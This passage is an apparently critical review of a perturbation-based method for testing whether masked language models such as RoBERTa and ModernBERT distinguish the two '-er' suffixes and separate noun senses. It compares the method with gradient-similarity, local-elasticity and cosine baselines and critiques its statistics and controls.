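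Malladi and colleagues tested a similar straight-line approximation by fine-tuning RoBERTa-base on 14 classification tasks, with 16 or 64 examples per label. They phrased each task as a gap to fill, such as "It was ___" after a film review. They required the approximation to recover at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning, and the inner products between gradients to stay roughly the same throughout fine-tuning. Eight of the 14 tasks consistently met both conditions. On a ninth, sorting news by topic, the gradients were good enough to solve the task, but the best fine-tuning run with Adam did not follow the approximation. Malladi and colleagues attribute this to the run's larger learning rate.

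Recovering half of an improvement is a lenient standard, and these runs were longer than one to five steps. More importantly, Malladi and colleagues' theory explains the good cases by assuming that the pre-trained model can almost do the task already, so fine-tuning has little to change. Single-example perturbation instead deliberately trains the model on an answer to which it assigns very low probability, so keeping the change small depends on taking few steps.

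*Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig et al., 2025) shows that explicitly penalising distance from the pre-trained weights makes fine-tuning equivalent to learning with the NTK. Rozner and Shain do not use this penalty.

There is also some direct evidence that gradients predict the effects of fine-tuning in language models. *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models* (2026) measures how well the gradients of a few selected training examples reconstruct the gradient of a test example. When the reconstruction was good enough, fine-tuning on the selected examples reliably made the model's original prediction for the test example more likely. Weak gradient similarity predicted the effect much less reliably. So the formula is probably more trustworthy for the largest transfer scores than for the small ones that a researcher might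 want to interpret as traces of a shared concept.

### Similarity from the network's point of view

*Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective* (2021) uses this kind of influence to define how similar two inputs are for a network. Charpiat, Girard and colleagues wanted to explain why a network they had trained to align maps of buildings with satellite photographs worked well even though its training maps were badly aligned. Three rounds of training and realignment had reduced the median error from 18 pixels to 3.5. A plausible explanation is that the errors of similar images average out, but testing this requires knowing which images the network treats as similar.

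Comparing the network's outputs would not settle it, since two inputs can get the same output for different reasons. Charpiat and colleagues instead ask how much the output for $x'$ would change if one trained the network to change its output for $x$. For a network with a single output $f$, the smallest weight change that raises $f(x)$ by a small amount $\varepsilon$ raises $f(x')$ by $\varepsilon\,k^N(x, x')$, where

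$$k^N(x, x') = \frac{\nabla f(x)\cdot\nabla f(x')}{\lVert\nabla f(x)\rVert^2}$$

In the invented example, this measure is 3/5 from the quacking sentence to the ducklings sentence and 1/5 to the dinner sentence. It is not symmetric either, so Charpiat and colleagues also define a correlation, which divides the inner product by the lengths of both gradients:

$$k^C(x, x') = \frac{\nabla f(x)\cdot\nabla f(x')}{\lVert\nabla f(x)\rVert\,\lVert\nabla f(x')\rVert}$$

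The correlation always lies between −1 and 1, and here it is about 0.95 for the ducklings sentence and 0.2 for the dinner sentence. Rozner and Shain's score is not normalised in this way, so a sentence with a large gradient will shift a lot regardless of the training sentence. This could push a different-class score above a same-class one.

Charpiat and colleagues suggest reducing the outputs of a classifier with many classes to a single number, for example by subtracting the gradient for a competing class from the gradient for the right one. They use the negative log-probability of each class as the output, so the difference is a gradient of log-odds. This is the same quantity as $\nabla g$, with an arbitrary competing class in place of "glam".

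### Local elasticity

He and Su (2019), in *The Local Elasticity of Neural Networks*, measured the influence by actually training. They call a network locally elastic if an update on one input changes its predictions for similar inputs a good deal and its predictions for dissimilar inputs very little. Suppose a gradient step on $x$ changes the prediction for $x$ itself by $\Delta(x)$ and the prediction for another input $x'$ by $\Delta(x')$. He and Su's relative similarity is the size of the second change as a fraction of the first:

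$$S_{\text{rel}} = \left|\frac{\Delta(x')}{\Delta(x)}\right|$$

A second version, the kernelised similarity, keeps the sign of the change and divides it by how strongly the loss pushed the output. For small steps, it approximates the inner product of the gradients.

Linear classifiers are not locally elastic. Their output is a weighted sum of the input's features, so the gradient with respect to the weights is the input, and training cannot change which inputs affect each other. For a classifier with one feature and a constant term, training on an input of 1 shifts the output for an input of 10 by 5.5 times as much as the output for the trained input. For a very wide two-layer network with random weights, He and Su derive the linear classifier's ratio multiplied by the share of neurons active for the trained input $x$ that are also active for the other input $x'$. Inputs that activate different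 neurons therefore have little influence on each other.

In simulations on two curved surfaces, the correlations between distance along the surface and relative change were −0.97 and −0.92 for ordinary networks, and −0.48 and −0.14 for linear networks.

The evidence from photographs is less consistent. He and Su updated ResNet-152, a large image classifier, on a picture of a tabby cat. Its predictions changed much more for a tiger cat than for a warplane, although the warplane picture was closer to the tabby picture pixel by pixel. Repeating this with 50 tabby cats gave a statistically significant difference in the same direction. But the average relative similarity they report was higher for warplanes (6.6) than for tiger cats (4.4). They do not explain the discrepancy. A few updates that barely changed the prediction for the tabby cat itself might have inflated the ratios.

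Their main test resembles Rozner and Shain's. They pooled images of two digits, such as 5 and 8, gave them all the same label, and trained a network to distinguish them from other digits. After each update on one of these images, they recorded how the predictions for all the others changed. They then applied k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to the resulting matrix to divide the images into two groups. The table gives the accuracy in per cent for a two-layer network with the kernelised similarity, on the six pairs of digits that k-means alone separates least accurately. Chance is 50%.

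| Digits | K-means alone | Transfer, random starting weights | Transfer, pre-trained weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 8 | 50.4 | 50.4 | 71.0 |
| 4 and 9 | 54.5 | 55.5 | 63.8 |
| 7 and 9 | 55.5 | 55.7 | 64.6 |
| 5 and 9 | 56.3 | 56.6 | 67.8 |
| 3 and 5 | 69.0 | 68.4 | 71.5 |
| 3 and 8 | 76.5 | 75.9 | 78.8 |

"Pre-trained" here means that the network was first trained to tell the mixed digits from the others. With random starting weights, transfer was always within a percentage point of K-means alone, which suggests that it mostly reflected how similar the images already were. An untrained network therefore shows how much transfer the inputs and the architecture produce before the network has learned much. This can be well above chance, as the 75.9% for 3 and 8 shows. In language, the equivalent of similar images is sentences with the same words.

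Pre-training helped for all six pairs in the table. He and Su write that it always does, but for 3 and 5 the relative similarity gave 50.3% with pre-trained weights and 58.5% with random ones. The choice of the other digits also affected accuracy. For 5 and 8, it was 71.0% when the network had to distinguish them from 3 and 9, which He and Su chose because a 3 looks like an 8 and a 9 looks like a 5. With five other choices, it was between 50.2% and 54.4%. Transfer revealed the difference between 5 and 8 mainly when learning that difference helped with the task.

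The results were weak on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. The relative similarity separated pairs of classes such as cats and birds with an accuracy of 50.2% to 63.0%, while K-means alone reached 50.3% to 52.4%. Linear networks reached at most 56.8% with the same measure.

The measure may be part of the problem. Dan, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamics of Local Elasticity During Training of Neural Nets*, found that natural extensions of relative similarity to networks with many outputs do not capture the effect well. They replaced the change in output with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the whole set of predicted probabilities has changed. On CIFAR-10 and two other image collections, their version showed much more clearly that updates mainly affect images of the same class. The divergence would also be a useful addition to the perturbation test,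 where log-odds track only two words.

### Does the method assume a geometry?

Perturbation fits no map and does not require a concept to lie along a straight line in the space of hidden states. But it still involves a geometry, because the formula for transfer contains an inner product. This qualifies Rozner and Shain's claim that perturbation makes no geometric assumptions and can therefore recover arbitrary representations.

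Charpiat and colleagues show what it compares. Let $a_i(x)$ be the activation of unit $i$ for input $x$, and let $b_j$ be the constant that neuron $j$ adds to its input, so that $\partial f/\partial b_j$ measures how strongly the output depends on that neuron. In a network that uses each weight only once,

$$\nabla f(x)\cdot\nabla f(x') = \sum_i \lambda_i(x,x')\; a_i(x)\, a_i(x')$$

$$\lambda_i(x,x') = \sum_{j \text{ reading } i} \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial b_j}\,\frac{\partial f(x')}{\partial b_j}$$

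Two inputs influence each other through a unit if the unit is active for both and the neurons it feeds into affect both outputs. For example, if a unit has activations of 2 and 3 on the two inputs, and the one neuron it feeds into has effects of 0.5 and 0.4 on the respective outputs, the unit contributes (2 × 3) × (0.5 × 0.4) = 1.2. If the neuron had no effect on one of the outputs, the contribution would be zero, however similar the activations. Weighting by effect is an advantage over comparing hidden states directly, because a hidden state may contain a lot that the model does not use for the prediction.

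A language model applies the same weights at every token, so the gradient for a sentence sums the contributions from all its positions before it is compared with the gradient for another sentence. Training on a sentence containing "duck" can therefore change the prediction for another sentence that has "duck" in a different position. Any other shared word can have the same effect, even in a model with random weights.

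The last layer makes the geometry easy to see. In a simple output layer, each word has its own vector of weights and its own constant, and its score is the inner product of that vector with the final hidden state $h$, plus the constant. When the experimenter replaces "duck" with "glam" in both sentences, this layer's share of the transfer after a plain step is

$$\eta\,(2\,h_T \cdot h_E + 2)$$

Part of the score is a direct comparison of the two final hidden states. The added 2 comes from the constants and makes "glam" more likely in every sentence, related or not. If the training and test items share no target words, as with "taller" and "older", this part disappears and all the transfer has to come from earlier layers, which makes the test stricter.

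The geometry also depends on how the model is parameterized. Suppose the first weight in the three-weight example is rescaled so that a unit change in it has a tenth of its former effect, which also divides its gradients by ten. The model's predictions stay the same, but a plain gradient step on the quacking sentence now shifts the ducklings sentence by 0.102 and the dinner sentence by 0.1, so the difference between the senses almost disappears. With Adam, the shifts would be 0.11 and 0.1. Charpiat and colleagues note that natural gradients, which measure the size of a weight change differently, would remove this dependence.

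A defender of the perturbation definition could accept that different optimisers give different answers. If representations are conduits for learning, they belong to a model together with a way of training it. This position is consistent, but it means that a claim that a model represents the senses of "duck" separately has to name the optimiser. The claim would be more convincing if it held under several optimisers.

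The claim about arbitrary representations is also too strong. Suppose two units encode a word's sense by whether they agree, so (1, 0) and (0, 1) mean the animal and (1, 1) means the food. The two animal patterns have an overlap of 0, but each has an overlap of 1 with the food pattern. If the downstream effects are equal and positive, the weights that read these units will carry a change from one animal pattern to the food pattern and not to the other animal pattern. A later layer might convert the disagreement into a single unit, whose weights would carry the change to the other animal pattern. The measured transfer would then depend on which effect was larger. Perturbation can detect some non-linear encodings that a linear probe misses, but only if the model turns them into overlapping activity somewhere.

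Gradient similarity can differ from other measures of how similar two texts are. *GradientSpace* (2025) compared 500 pairs of sentences in Llama 2-7B and found that input embedding similarity poorly predicted gradient similarity. *Uncovering Gaps in How Humans and LLMs Interpret Subjective Language* (2025) used gradients to compare phrases in Mistral 7B. Phrases about length and emotion were mostly related as one would expect, but "historical" and "negative" also came out as similar, although people do not see them that way. A training-based measure can reveal associations that nobody thought to look for, but it may also pick up overlap unrelated to meaning.

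### Was it the first method of its kind?

Earlier work leaves little support for Rozner and Shain's broad claim that theirs is the first method to ground representation in learning. The priming experiments count against it, as do two papers on similarity that Rozner and Shain do not cite. Charpiat and colleagues defined similarity for a network by the effect of a training step, and He and Su used such effects to find classes that were not in the training labels. *Empirical influence functions to understand the logic of fine-tuning* (2024) is an even closer precedent. It proposes training on a single sample in isolation to see how the output changes, in the hope that such influences will be easier to understand than everything the model does.

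Charpiat and colleagues and He and Su wrote about similar inputs, which is different from writing about concepts, because two sentences can influence each other without sharing any concept worth naming. But the priming researchers did write about representations. Rozner and Shain add the deliberately wrong answer and a set of matched controls, and they apply the test to several kinds of linguistic categories. This is a substantial contribution to method even without the larger claim.

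### Why transfer does not show where a concept is

A transfer score adds up the contributions of every weight in the model into a single number. In the three-weight example, the gradients (2, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 0) gave an inner product of 3, but (0, 0, 3) and (0, 0, 1) would also give 3. Two models could therefore show the same transfer between the same sentences while storing the sense of "duck" in entirely different ways.

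Rozner and Shain acknowledge that their method does not reveal how a model encodes word senses or how to intervene on the encoding. DAS at least produces a direction in the hidden states that a researcher can use to push a model from one reading towards another. Perturbation produces a model trained to output "glam". Further training would make it output "glam" more often, but would not make it interpret a roast duck as a live one.

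Restricting the updates to some of the weights could narrow things down. Rozner and Shain leave this to future work, but the formula already suggests how to start, because an inner product over all weights is the sum of the inner products for each layer $\ell$:

$$\nabla g(E)\cdot\nabla g(T) = \sum_{\ell} \nabla_{\ell}\, g(E)\cdot\nabla_{\ell}\, g(T)$$

If each weight in the example were a layer, then after a plain step the first layer would contribute 0.2 to the ducklings sentence and nothing to the dinner sentence, while the second would contribute 0.1 to both. All the selectivity would come from the first layer, and the second would only make "glam" more likely in general. An experimenter could then train the first layer alone, with every other layer frozen, and check whether the senses still separate.

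*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) compared 400 aligned and 400 misaligned training examples using gradients from only the final attention projection layer. Even that one layer gives more than 26 million numbers per example. *Where You Backpropagate Matters* (2026) instead divides the gradient by token position and studies the kernel that results from training through a single token. Applying this to "A ___ quacks" might show whether the change reaches other sentences through "quacks", the only word that indicates the sense.

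LoRA, which fine-tunes a model through small added matrices, would probably be less informative because it would blend the contributions of the weights much as full fine-tuning does. Malladi and colleagues prove that, where the straight-line approximation holds for plain gradient descent, LoRA with large enough matrices leaves the inner products almost unchanged. LoRA could still reduce the compute the test needs.

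A weight's gradient depends on everything the model does after that weight, so training an early layer can have selective effects because a much later layer distinguishes the senses. The layer-by-layer sum shows where a small change would have selective effects, but a researcher would still have to intervene on the model's hidden states to find out where it computes the distinction.

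## Two uses of the suffix -er

In the first of their three experiments, Rozner and Shain tested whether masked models distinguish the "-er" in "taller", which turns an adjective into a comparative, from the "-er" in "teacher", which turns a verb into a noun. Because the two suffixes are spelled the same, a model that tracked only letters or word pieces would have no basis for distinguishing them. *Emergent morpho-phonological representations in self-supervised speech models* (2025), which examines models that learn from recorded speech, proposes studying the same two suffixes in future work, as in "bigger" and "buyer".

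The words come from the Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS), which Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka (2016) introduced in *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings*. It includes 50 comparatives such as "stronger" and 50 nouns such as "provider", each paired with its base form. Gladkova and colleagues left out words that the dictionary database WordNet lists under more than one part of speech. This should exclude words like "cooler", which can be a comparative or a box for drinks.

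For each word, Rozner and Shain took one sentence from the corpus that Charpentier and Samuel built for GPT-BERT (*GPT or BERT*, 2024). Two words did not occur in the corpus, which left 98 sentences. Each remapping removes the suffix, so "taller" becomes "tall" and "teacher" becomes "teach".

### Trained and untrained models

The table gives clusterability, the chance that a same-class pair of sentences shows more transfer than a different-class pair.

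| Model | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT-base | 0.837 | 0.529 |
| ModernBERT-large | 0.857 | 0.537 |
| RoBERTa-base | 0.867 | 0.514 |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.889 | 0.518 |
| GPT-BERT | 0.737 | 0.537 |

All five trained models separate the two classes, GPT-BERT least clearly. The five untrained models all score slightly above 0.5. Perhaps some word pieces are more common in one class, which would give even an untrained model a faint signal.

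For RoBERTa-large, Rozner and Shain also estimated the size of the transfer with a linear regression. In the trained model, transfer averaged 1.73 log-odds within a class and 0.003 between classes. After training on "tall" in place of "taller" in one sentence, the model's odds of dropping the suffix from another comparative therefore rise by a factor of about 5.6 on average, while its odds of writing "teach" for "teacher" hardly change.

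The factor of 5.6 is an average over very different cases. The regression sorts sentence pairs into four groups by how the model's tokenizer splits the two "-er" words, and weights the groups equally regardless of size.

| Tokens in the two "-er" words | Untrained, same class | Untrained, different class | Trained, same class | Trained, different class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One each | −0.10 | −0.09 | 3.32 | 0.08 |
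| One in one word, several in the other | −0.10 | −0.06 | 1.34 | −0.14 |
| Several each, different last token | −0.17 | −0.10 | 0.95 | 0.03 |
| Several each, same last token | 2.6 | 3.3 | 1.3 | 0.04 |
| Average of the four | 0.56 | 0.75 | 1.73 | 0.003 |

In the trained model, same-class transfer multiplies the odds by from 2.6 (two words with different last tokens) to 28 (two single-token words). Different-class transfer is small in every row, so its near-zero average does not come from large effects cancelling out.

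### What the untrained model does show

In the untrained model, training on one word multiplies the odds for another by about 13 within a class and 27 between classes if both words end in the same token. If they end in different tokens, transfer is slightly negative and almost the same for both classes.

We would expect the output layer to produce the shared-token effect. If the tokenizer splits two words so that both end in the token "er", lowering that token's probability in a sentence with one word changes weights that also determine its probability in a sentence with the other. A random model has learned nothing about when "er" is appropriate, so it has no learned distinction that would limit the change to comparatives.

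This makes a score near 0.5 in the control more informative, because it shows that the training was strong enough to change a random model. The training multiplied some odds by 27, so the test can detect transfer in an untrained model when there is a reason for it.

The untrained model also controls for the effect of words in the surrounding sentences. Many comparatives are followed by "than", and a shared context word could carry a change from one sentence to another even in a random network. If that happened here, the untrained model should show more transfer within classes than between them. Among words without a shared last token, its transfer is about −0.12 within classes and −0.08 between them, so any such effect was too small to matter.

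Rozner and Shain write that perturbation finds "no structure" in untrained models. This is too strong, because shared tokens are a kind of structure and the test detects them clearly. The results support the narrower claim that the untrained model does not separate the two uses of "-er".

Training almost reverses the pattern. Between "taller" words and "teacher" words with the same last token, transfer falls from 3.3 (a factor of 27) to 0.04 (an increase of about 4%). Within a class it falls much less, from 2.6 to 1.3. Rozner and Shain conclude that RoBERTa learns to disregard superficially shared tokens and prioritize the whole word. A shared token may still have some effect, since transfer between multi-token words of the same class is higher when their last tokens match (1.3) than when they differ (0.95).

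### Stripes in the matrix

The untrained model's transfer matrix has vertical stripes, which means some test sentences shift more than others whatever the model was trained on. This could be a problem for the control if the same sentences always stood out, because some property of them, such as their length, might be affecting the scores.

To check this, Rozner and Shain created seven versions of RoBERTa-large with different random weights and computed a transfer matrix for each, using the sentences they had set aside for tuning. They took a 33-by-33 block of scores in which no two words shared a token, and correlated it between each of the 21 pairs of models. They then shuffled the columns 10,000 times and recomputed the average correlation each time.

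If the stripes fell on the same sentences in every model, the real average should exceed most of the shuffled ones. But 72% of the shuffled averages were higher than the real one, and shuffling whole matrices gave almost the same figure (p = 0.725). The stripes therefore seem to depend on the particular random weights. The test covers only about a third of the sentences, and it compares the stripes, not the clusterability scores. Rozner and Shain do not report how much clusterability varies across the seven models, which would show how far an untrained model's score can differ from 0.5 by chance.

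### Pairs that share sentences

The stripes also illustrate a problem with the p-values. The regression uses 9,506 observations, but they come from only 98 sentences. Averaging the two directions gives 4,753 pairs, and each pair counts once for the trained model and once for the untrained one. Every sentence belongs to 97 pairs. If one sentence is unusually easy to shift, its 97 scores will all tend to be high, and an ordinary regression will treat them as 97 separate pieces of evidence.

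Political scientists have the same difficulty with data on pairs of countries. In *Cluster-Robust Variance Estimation for Dyadic Data*, Aronow, Samii and Assenova (2013) simulated data in which each unit affected every pair it belonged to. Standard errors that ignored this overlap were far too small with up to 150 units, including a case with 100 units and 4,950 pairs, close to the numbers here. In *Dyadic Clustering in International Relations* (2021), Carlson, Incerti and Aronow reanalysed published studies and found that the reported standard errors were on average about half the corrected ones, although 67% of the significant findings remained significant after correction.

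Rozner and Shain mention no correction of this kind, so their p-values are probably too small. The main result is large enough to hold anyway. For single-token words of the same class, the trained model's transfer is 3.32 with a reported uncertainty of 0.08. Even if the true uncertainty were five times as large, the transfer would still be about eight times that uncertainty. I put no weight on the small effects, such as the −0.14 between classes, which Rozner and Shain report as significant at p < 0.001.

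A simple remedy is to shuffle the class labels of the 98 sentences many times, recompute clusterability each time, and count how often the shuffled score reaches the real one. This keeps each sentence's scores together. *Categorical representation from sound and sight in the ventral occipito-temporal cortex*, a brain-imaging study, used 10,000 such shuffles because the entries of its similarity matrices were not independent either. This test would also help compare methods, since the clusterability scores come without a margin of error.

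### Words of several tokens

Perturbation works much better on words that are a single token. The next table compares it with the cosine similarity of hidden states, which is 1 when two hidden states point in the same direction and decreases as the angle between them grows. For this baseline, Rozner and Shain ran each model on the intact sentences and took the hidden state at the "-er" word, averaging over its tokens if there were several. They report scores for the last layer and for the highest-scoring layer, which they chose after seeing the results.

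| Model | Perturbation: all | Single-token | Multi-token | Best-layer cosine: all | Single-token | Multi-token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT-base | 0.837 | 0.940 | 0.788 | 0.912 | 0.971 | 0.931 |
| ModernBERT-large | 0.857 | 0.956 | 0.807 | 0.883 | 0.920 | 0.930 |
| RoBERTa-base | 0.867 | 0.957 | 0.774 | 0.868 | 0.915 | 0.880 |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.889 | 0.981 | 0.796 | 0.893 | 0.944 | 0.917 |
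| GPT-BERT | 0.737 | 0.987 | 0.723 | 0.908 | 0.964 | 0.914 |

Over all words, best-layer cosine scores higher than perturbation in every model, though the gaps of 0.001 and 0.004 for the two RoBERTa models are too small to be meaningful. On single-token words, perturbation scores higher in every model except ModernBERT-base. Perturbation also scores higher than last-layer cosine over all words in all five models, where last-layer scores range from 0.657 to 0.772.

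The tokenizer matters a lot to GPT-BERT's results. The model has the lowest perturbation score overall but the highest on single-token words. Charpentier and Samuel gave their base-sized model a vocabulary of only 16,384 tokens, so it splits many words that a larger vocabulary would keep whole. Its low overall score may therefore be a poor measure of what it has learned. Rozner and Shain also observe that transfer among its "teacher" words is relatively weak, and suggest that suffixes that change a word's part of speech are harder to generalise.

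Multi-token words are difficult partly for a technical reason. Rozner and Shain point out that a word like "merrier" may take several tokens while "merry" takes one, so the original and altered strings no longer line up token by token.

Such words are also awkward to score with a masked model. Kauf and Ivanova (2023), in *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring*, give the example of "souvenir", which BERT splits into "so", "uven" and "ir". An older method hid one token at a time, which made the word seem far more probable than it was, because "so" is easy to guess when "uvenir" is visible. When Kauf and Ivanova hide a token, they also hide all the later tokens of the same word, and Rozner and Shain use this method.

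But the experimenter still has to fix the number of tokens in advance, as Kauf and Ivanova acknowledge. If "taller" and "tall" are each a single token, the model can score both in the same gap. "Merrier" needs several gaps and "merry" needs one, so the log-odds compare probabilities computed from slightly different inputs, and the number of gaps in each input gives some information about the length of the answer.

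Rozner and Shain leave open another explanation, that the model's shared representations are weaker for multi-token words. The cosine scores count somewhat against this, because the best layer still separates these words with a clusterability of 0.880 to 0.931. However, cosine has an advantage here because the model has "merrier" in its input when it produces the hidden state, whereas perturbation hides the word during both training and testing.

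Tokenization also affects cosine. In four of the five models, its last-layer score over all words is lower than its score for single-token or multi-token words alone, which suggests that comparing words across the two groups lowers the score. A more common criticism of cosine is that all hidden states in a transformer tend to point in similar directions, which *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024) investigates. This matters less here because clusterability depends only on the order of the similarity scores.

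The comparison between the two methods is not very clean. Rozner and Shain chose the cosine layer by its score on the test sentences, which favours cosine, but they also tuned perturbation's training settings on other labelled sentences. Their case for perturbation is that other methods find structure in untrained models, but they report untrained scores only for perturbation. Untrained cosine scores would have been useful too. Perturbation does add evidence that the distinction affects how the model learns, which similarity between hidden states cannot establish.

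### What carries the change

The controls show that the two classes separate because of something RoBERTa-large learned. Rozner and Shain altered the remappings and repeated the experiment to find out what it was.

| Change to the experiment | All words | Single-token | Multi-token |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: raise "tall", lower "taller" | 0.889 | 0.981 | 0.796 |
| Raise "tall" only | 0.831 | 0.963 | 0.755 |
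| Remove the context | 0.792 | 0.995 | 0.681 |
| Raise "blue", lower "taller" | 0.767 | 0.836 | 0.738 |
| Raise "blue" only | 0.743 | 0.782 | 0.717 |
| Raise "talleze", lower "taller" | 0.709 | 0.794 | 0.665 |

In the second row, the loss omits the contrast, so the model is trained to produce "tall" but not directly trained to avoid "taller". The classes still separate well. The contrast mainly makes the effect larger. For single-token words, the gap between same-class and different-class transfer is 3.24 with the contrast and 1.96 without it.

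Training the model to put "blue" where "taller" or "teacher" belongs shows how much the context contributes. The training target is the same for both classes and is unrelated to the suffix, so any separation has to come from the sentences around the gap. Clusterability is 0.743, well above chance, so a substantial part of the original result could come from the model's sensitivity to whether the gap takes a comparative, as in "The man was ___ than the boy", or a noun, as in "The ___ marked the homework".

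Earlier work makes this plausible. In *Testing for Grammatical Category Abstraction in Neural Language Models* (2021), Kim and Smolensky trained BERT-large on two new words, each in a single sentence that revealed its part of speech. They updated only the two words' vectors. When one word was a noun and the other an adjective, BERT then gave the right word the higher probability in new sentences 83.1% of the time, although this took an average of 51 passes over the training sentences. Misra and Kim (2023), in *Abstraction via exemplars?*, found that the vectors of such new words move towards those of familiar words of the same category. A masked model can therefore learn from one sentence what kind of gap a word fits, without help from a suffix.

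But "blue" is usually an adjective, so it may spread more readily to gaps that need an adjective than to gaps that need a noun. A nonsense word would have been a better test of context alone. The untrained control also doesn't establish what the model has learned about these gaps. A model that had only learned to expect a comparative before "than" might produce some of the same separation, much as the word-counting models passed the earlier priming test.

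Removing the context lowers clusterability for multi-token words to 0.681, which Rozner and Shain describe as no longer separated, though it is still clearly above 0.5. For single-token words, clusterability rises to 0.995, which is almost perfect. The gap between same-class and different-class transfer also grows to 12.1, which corresponds to a factor of about 180,000 in the odds.

The gradient formula for transfer suggests why so little input is enough. If neither the training item nor the test item has a context, the model receives the same input for every single-token word, namely a lone gap. Let $u_w$ be the output layer's vector for word $w$. For a small, plain gradient step, the transfer from "taller" to "older" is then

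$$\mathcal{R} \approx \eta\,(u_{\text{old}} - u_{\text{older}})^{\top} M\,(u_{\text{tall}} - u_{\text{taller}})$$

where the matrix $M$ depends only on the model and the lone gap, so it is the same for every pair of words. All the information about class has to come from the two differences. Transfer is large if the step from "taller" to "tall" resembles the step from "older" to "old". The real shifts are far too large for the formula to predict their size, but it shows where the separation can come from.

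Gladkova and colleagues built BATS for a similar comparison. They solved analogies such as "strong is to stronger as tall is to what?" by subtracting the vector of "strong" from that of "stronger" and adding the result to the vector of "tall". Using vectors computed from word counts, they got up to 61% of the comparatives right but only 1% or 2% of the nouns in "-er". Clusterability is an easier test, because the steps within a class only have to resemble one another more than they resemble steps in the other class. Still, the near-perfect score without context may reflect regularities in the model's vocabulary that have little to do with how it processes sentences.

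Context and vocabulary seem to matter to different degrees for single-token and multi-token words. For single-token words, the words without their contexts give 0.995 and the contexts with "blue" give 0.782. For multi-token words, the figures are 0.681 and 0.717. Rozner and Shain suggest that the model may rely more on context to form a stable representation of a word it has to assemble from several tokens.

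The invented suffix gives the lowest score overall. Rozner and Shain trained the model to write "talleze" for "taller" and tested whether it would also write forms like "oldeze". They suggest that transfer is weaker because the model probably has no existing representation of words in "-eze", and they note that these words always take several tokens. Another likely reason for the low score is that all the altered words end in "-eze", whichever class they belong to, so any general tendency to produce that ending would increase transfer between classes as well as within them.

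The single-token results also make it less clear that the experiment is about a suffix. When "taller" is one token, the model's input does not separate "tall" from "-er", yet the classes separate best for single-token words. The model has evidently learned that "taller" is related to "tall" as "older" is to "old", but it could have learned this without learning that the two comparatives share an ending.

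BATS also includes words that could test this further, such as the superlative "strongest" and nouns with other suffixes, such as "argument" from "argue". If corrupting "taller" affected "strongest" as much as it affects "older", the model would seem to share something between all graded forms of adjectives. If corrupting "teacher" affected "argument" as much as it affects "singer", the relevant class would be nouns made from verbs, and the suffix "-er" would have no special role.

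## Different senses of the same noun

For single-token words in the suffix experiment, the words alone were enough to separate the classes almost perfectly. That cannot happen in the second experiment, because every sentence in a comparison contains the same noun and gets the same wrong replacement. Rozner and Shain train a masked model to fill the gap in "He is eating an ___" with "glam" instead of "apple". They measure how far the odds of "glam" against "apple" shift in other sentences about the fruit and in sentences about the company. Any difference between the two sets of sentences must come from the words around the noun.

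### Twenty nouns from Wikipedia

The sentences come from CoarseWSD-20, which Loureiro, Pilehvar and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Analysis and Evaluation of Language Models for Word Sense Disambiguation*. The dataset covers 20 nouns with two to five senses each. For example, "crane" can mean a machine or a bird, and "mole" can mean an animal, a spy, a unit in chemistry, a sauce or a structure in a harbour. The senses are deliberately easy to tell apart. People who sorted 50 sentences per noun by sense got at least 96% right for every noun except "bass" (90%) and "club" (86%).

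Two experts chose the nouns and senses. The label for each sentence comes from the Wikipedia page that the noun links to, with a partly automatic check for errors, although Rozner and Shain describe the labels as the work of expert annotators.

For each noun, Rozner and Shain used up to 100 test sentences, divided as evenly as possible among the senses. Some senses had too few sentences (the deck of a house had only seven), so the total is 1,606 instead of 2,000. Each sentence served in turn as the training item, which gave about 136,000 scores. The table shows clusterability averaged over the 20 nouns.

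| Model | Perturbation, untrained | Perturbation, trained | Last-layer cosine | Best-layer cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base | 0.502 | 0.811 | 0.759 | 0.798 |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.515 | 0.845 | 0.816 | 0.889 |
| ModernBERT-base | 0.556 | 0.829 | 0.738 | 0.755 |
| ModernBERT-large | 0.553 | 0.871 | 0.769 | 0.801 |
| GPT-BERT | 0.563 | 0.692 | 0.693 | 0.713 |

All five trained models separate the senses, and the untrained models perform close to chance. GPT-BERT gains the least from training, perhaps partly because its tokenizer always splits five of the nouns into two tokens.

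Perturbation scores higher than the best cosine layer in three of the five models, even though the best layer was again chosen after seeing the results. Rozner and Shain suggest that word senses may therefore influence models even more than the similarity of hidden states implies. The scores don't support this, because clusterability measures how cleanly classes separate, not how strongly they influence the model.

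As in the suffix experiment, the cosine baseline is computed with the noun in the input, unlike the perturbation measure. A closer baseline would be the cosine similarity of the hidden states at the gap when the noun is left out of the input. In a small step of plain gradient descent, the output layer's share of the transfer depends on the inner product of those states, so this baseline would show how much the fine-tuning adds.

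"Glam" might be a poor tracer for some nouns because it brings glam rock to mind. It could fit sentences about bass guitars or the singer Seal better than sentences about ships or marine animals. Rozner and Shain therefore tried three other replacements in ModernBERT-large. Clusterability was 0.871 with "glam", 0.865 with "acuity", 0.883 with "aaaa" and 0.889 with "nonce". Two of the others did better even though the training settings had been tuned for "glam", so the result does not depend on that word. The four scores span 0.024, which is more than perturbation's lead of 0.013 over cosine in RoBERTa-base, so that lead is too small to mean much.

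### Related senses and mislabelled chairs

"Square" has four senses in the data: the shape, a company, a town square, and a number such as 4 or 9. ModernBERT-large separates them with a clusterability of 0.94, compared with 0.87 for last-layer cosine. Transfer between the shape and the town square is visibly stronger than transfer from either to the company. There also seems to be transfer between the archer's bow and the violinist's bow. Rozner and Shain interpret this as graded relatedness, since a town square shares a notion of shape with the geometric figure.

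Another explanation is that the sentences are about similar things. Loureiro and colleagues mention a sentence about a "small square park" that is labeled with the shape sense, but BERT grouped it with the town squares. If many of the shape sentences describe parks and buildings, they will resemble sentences about town squares whether or not the model connects the two meanings.

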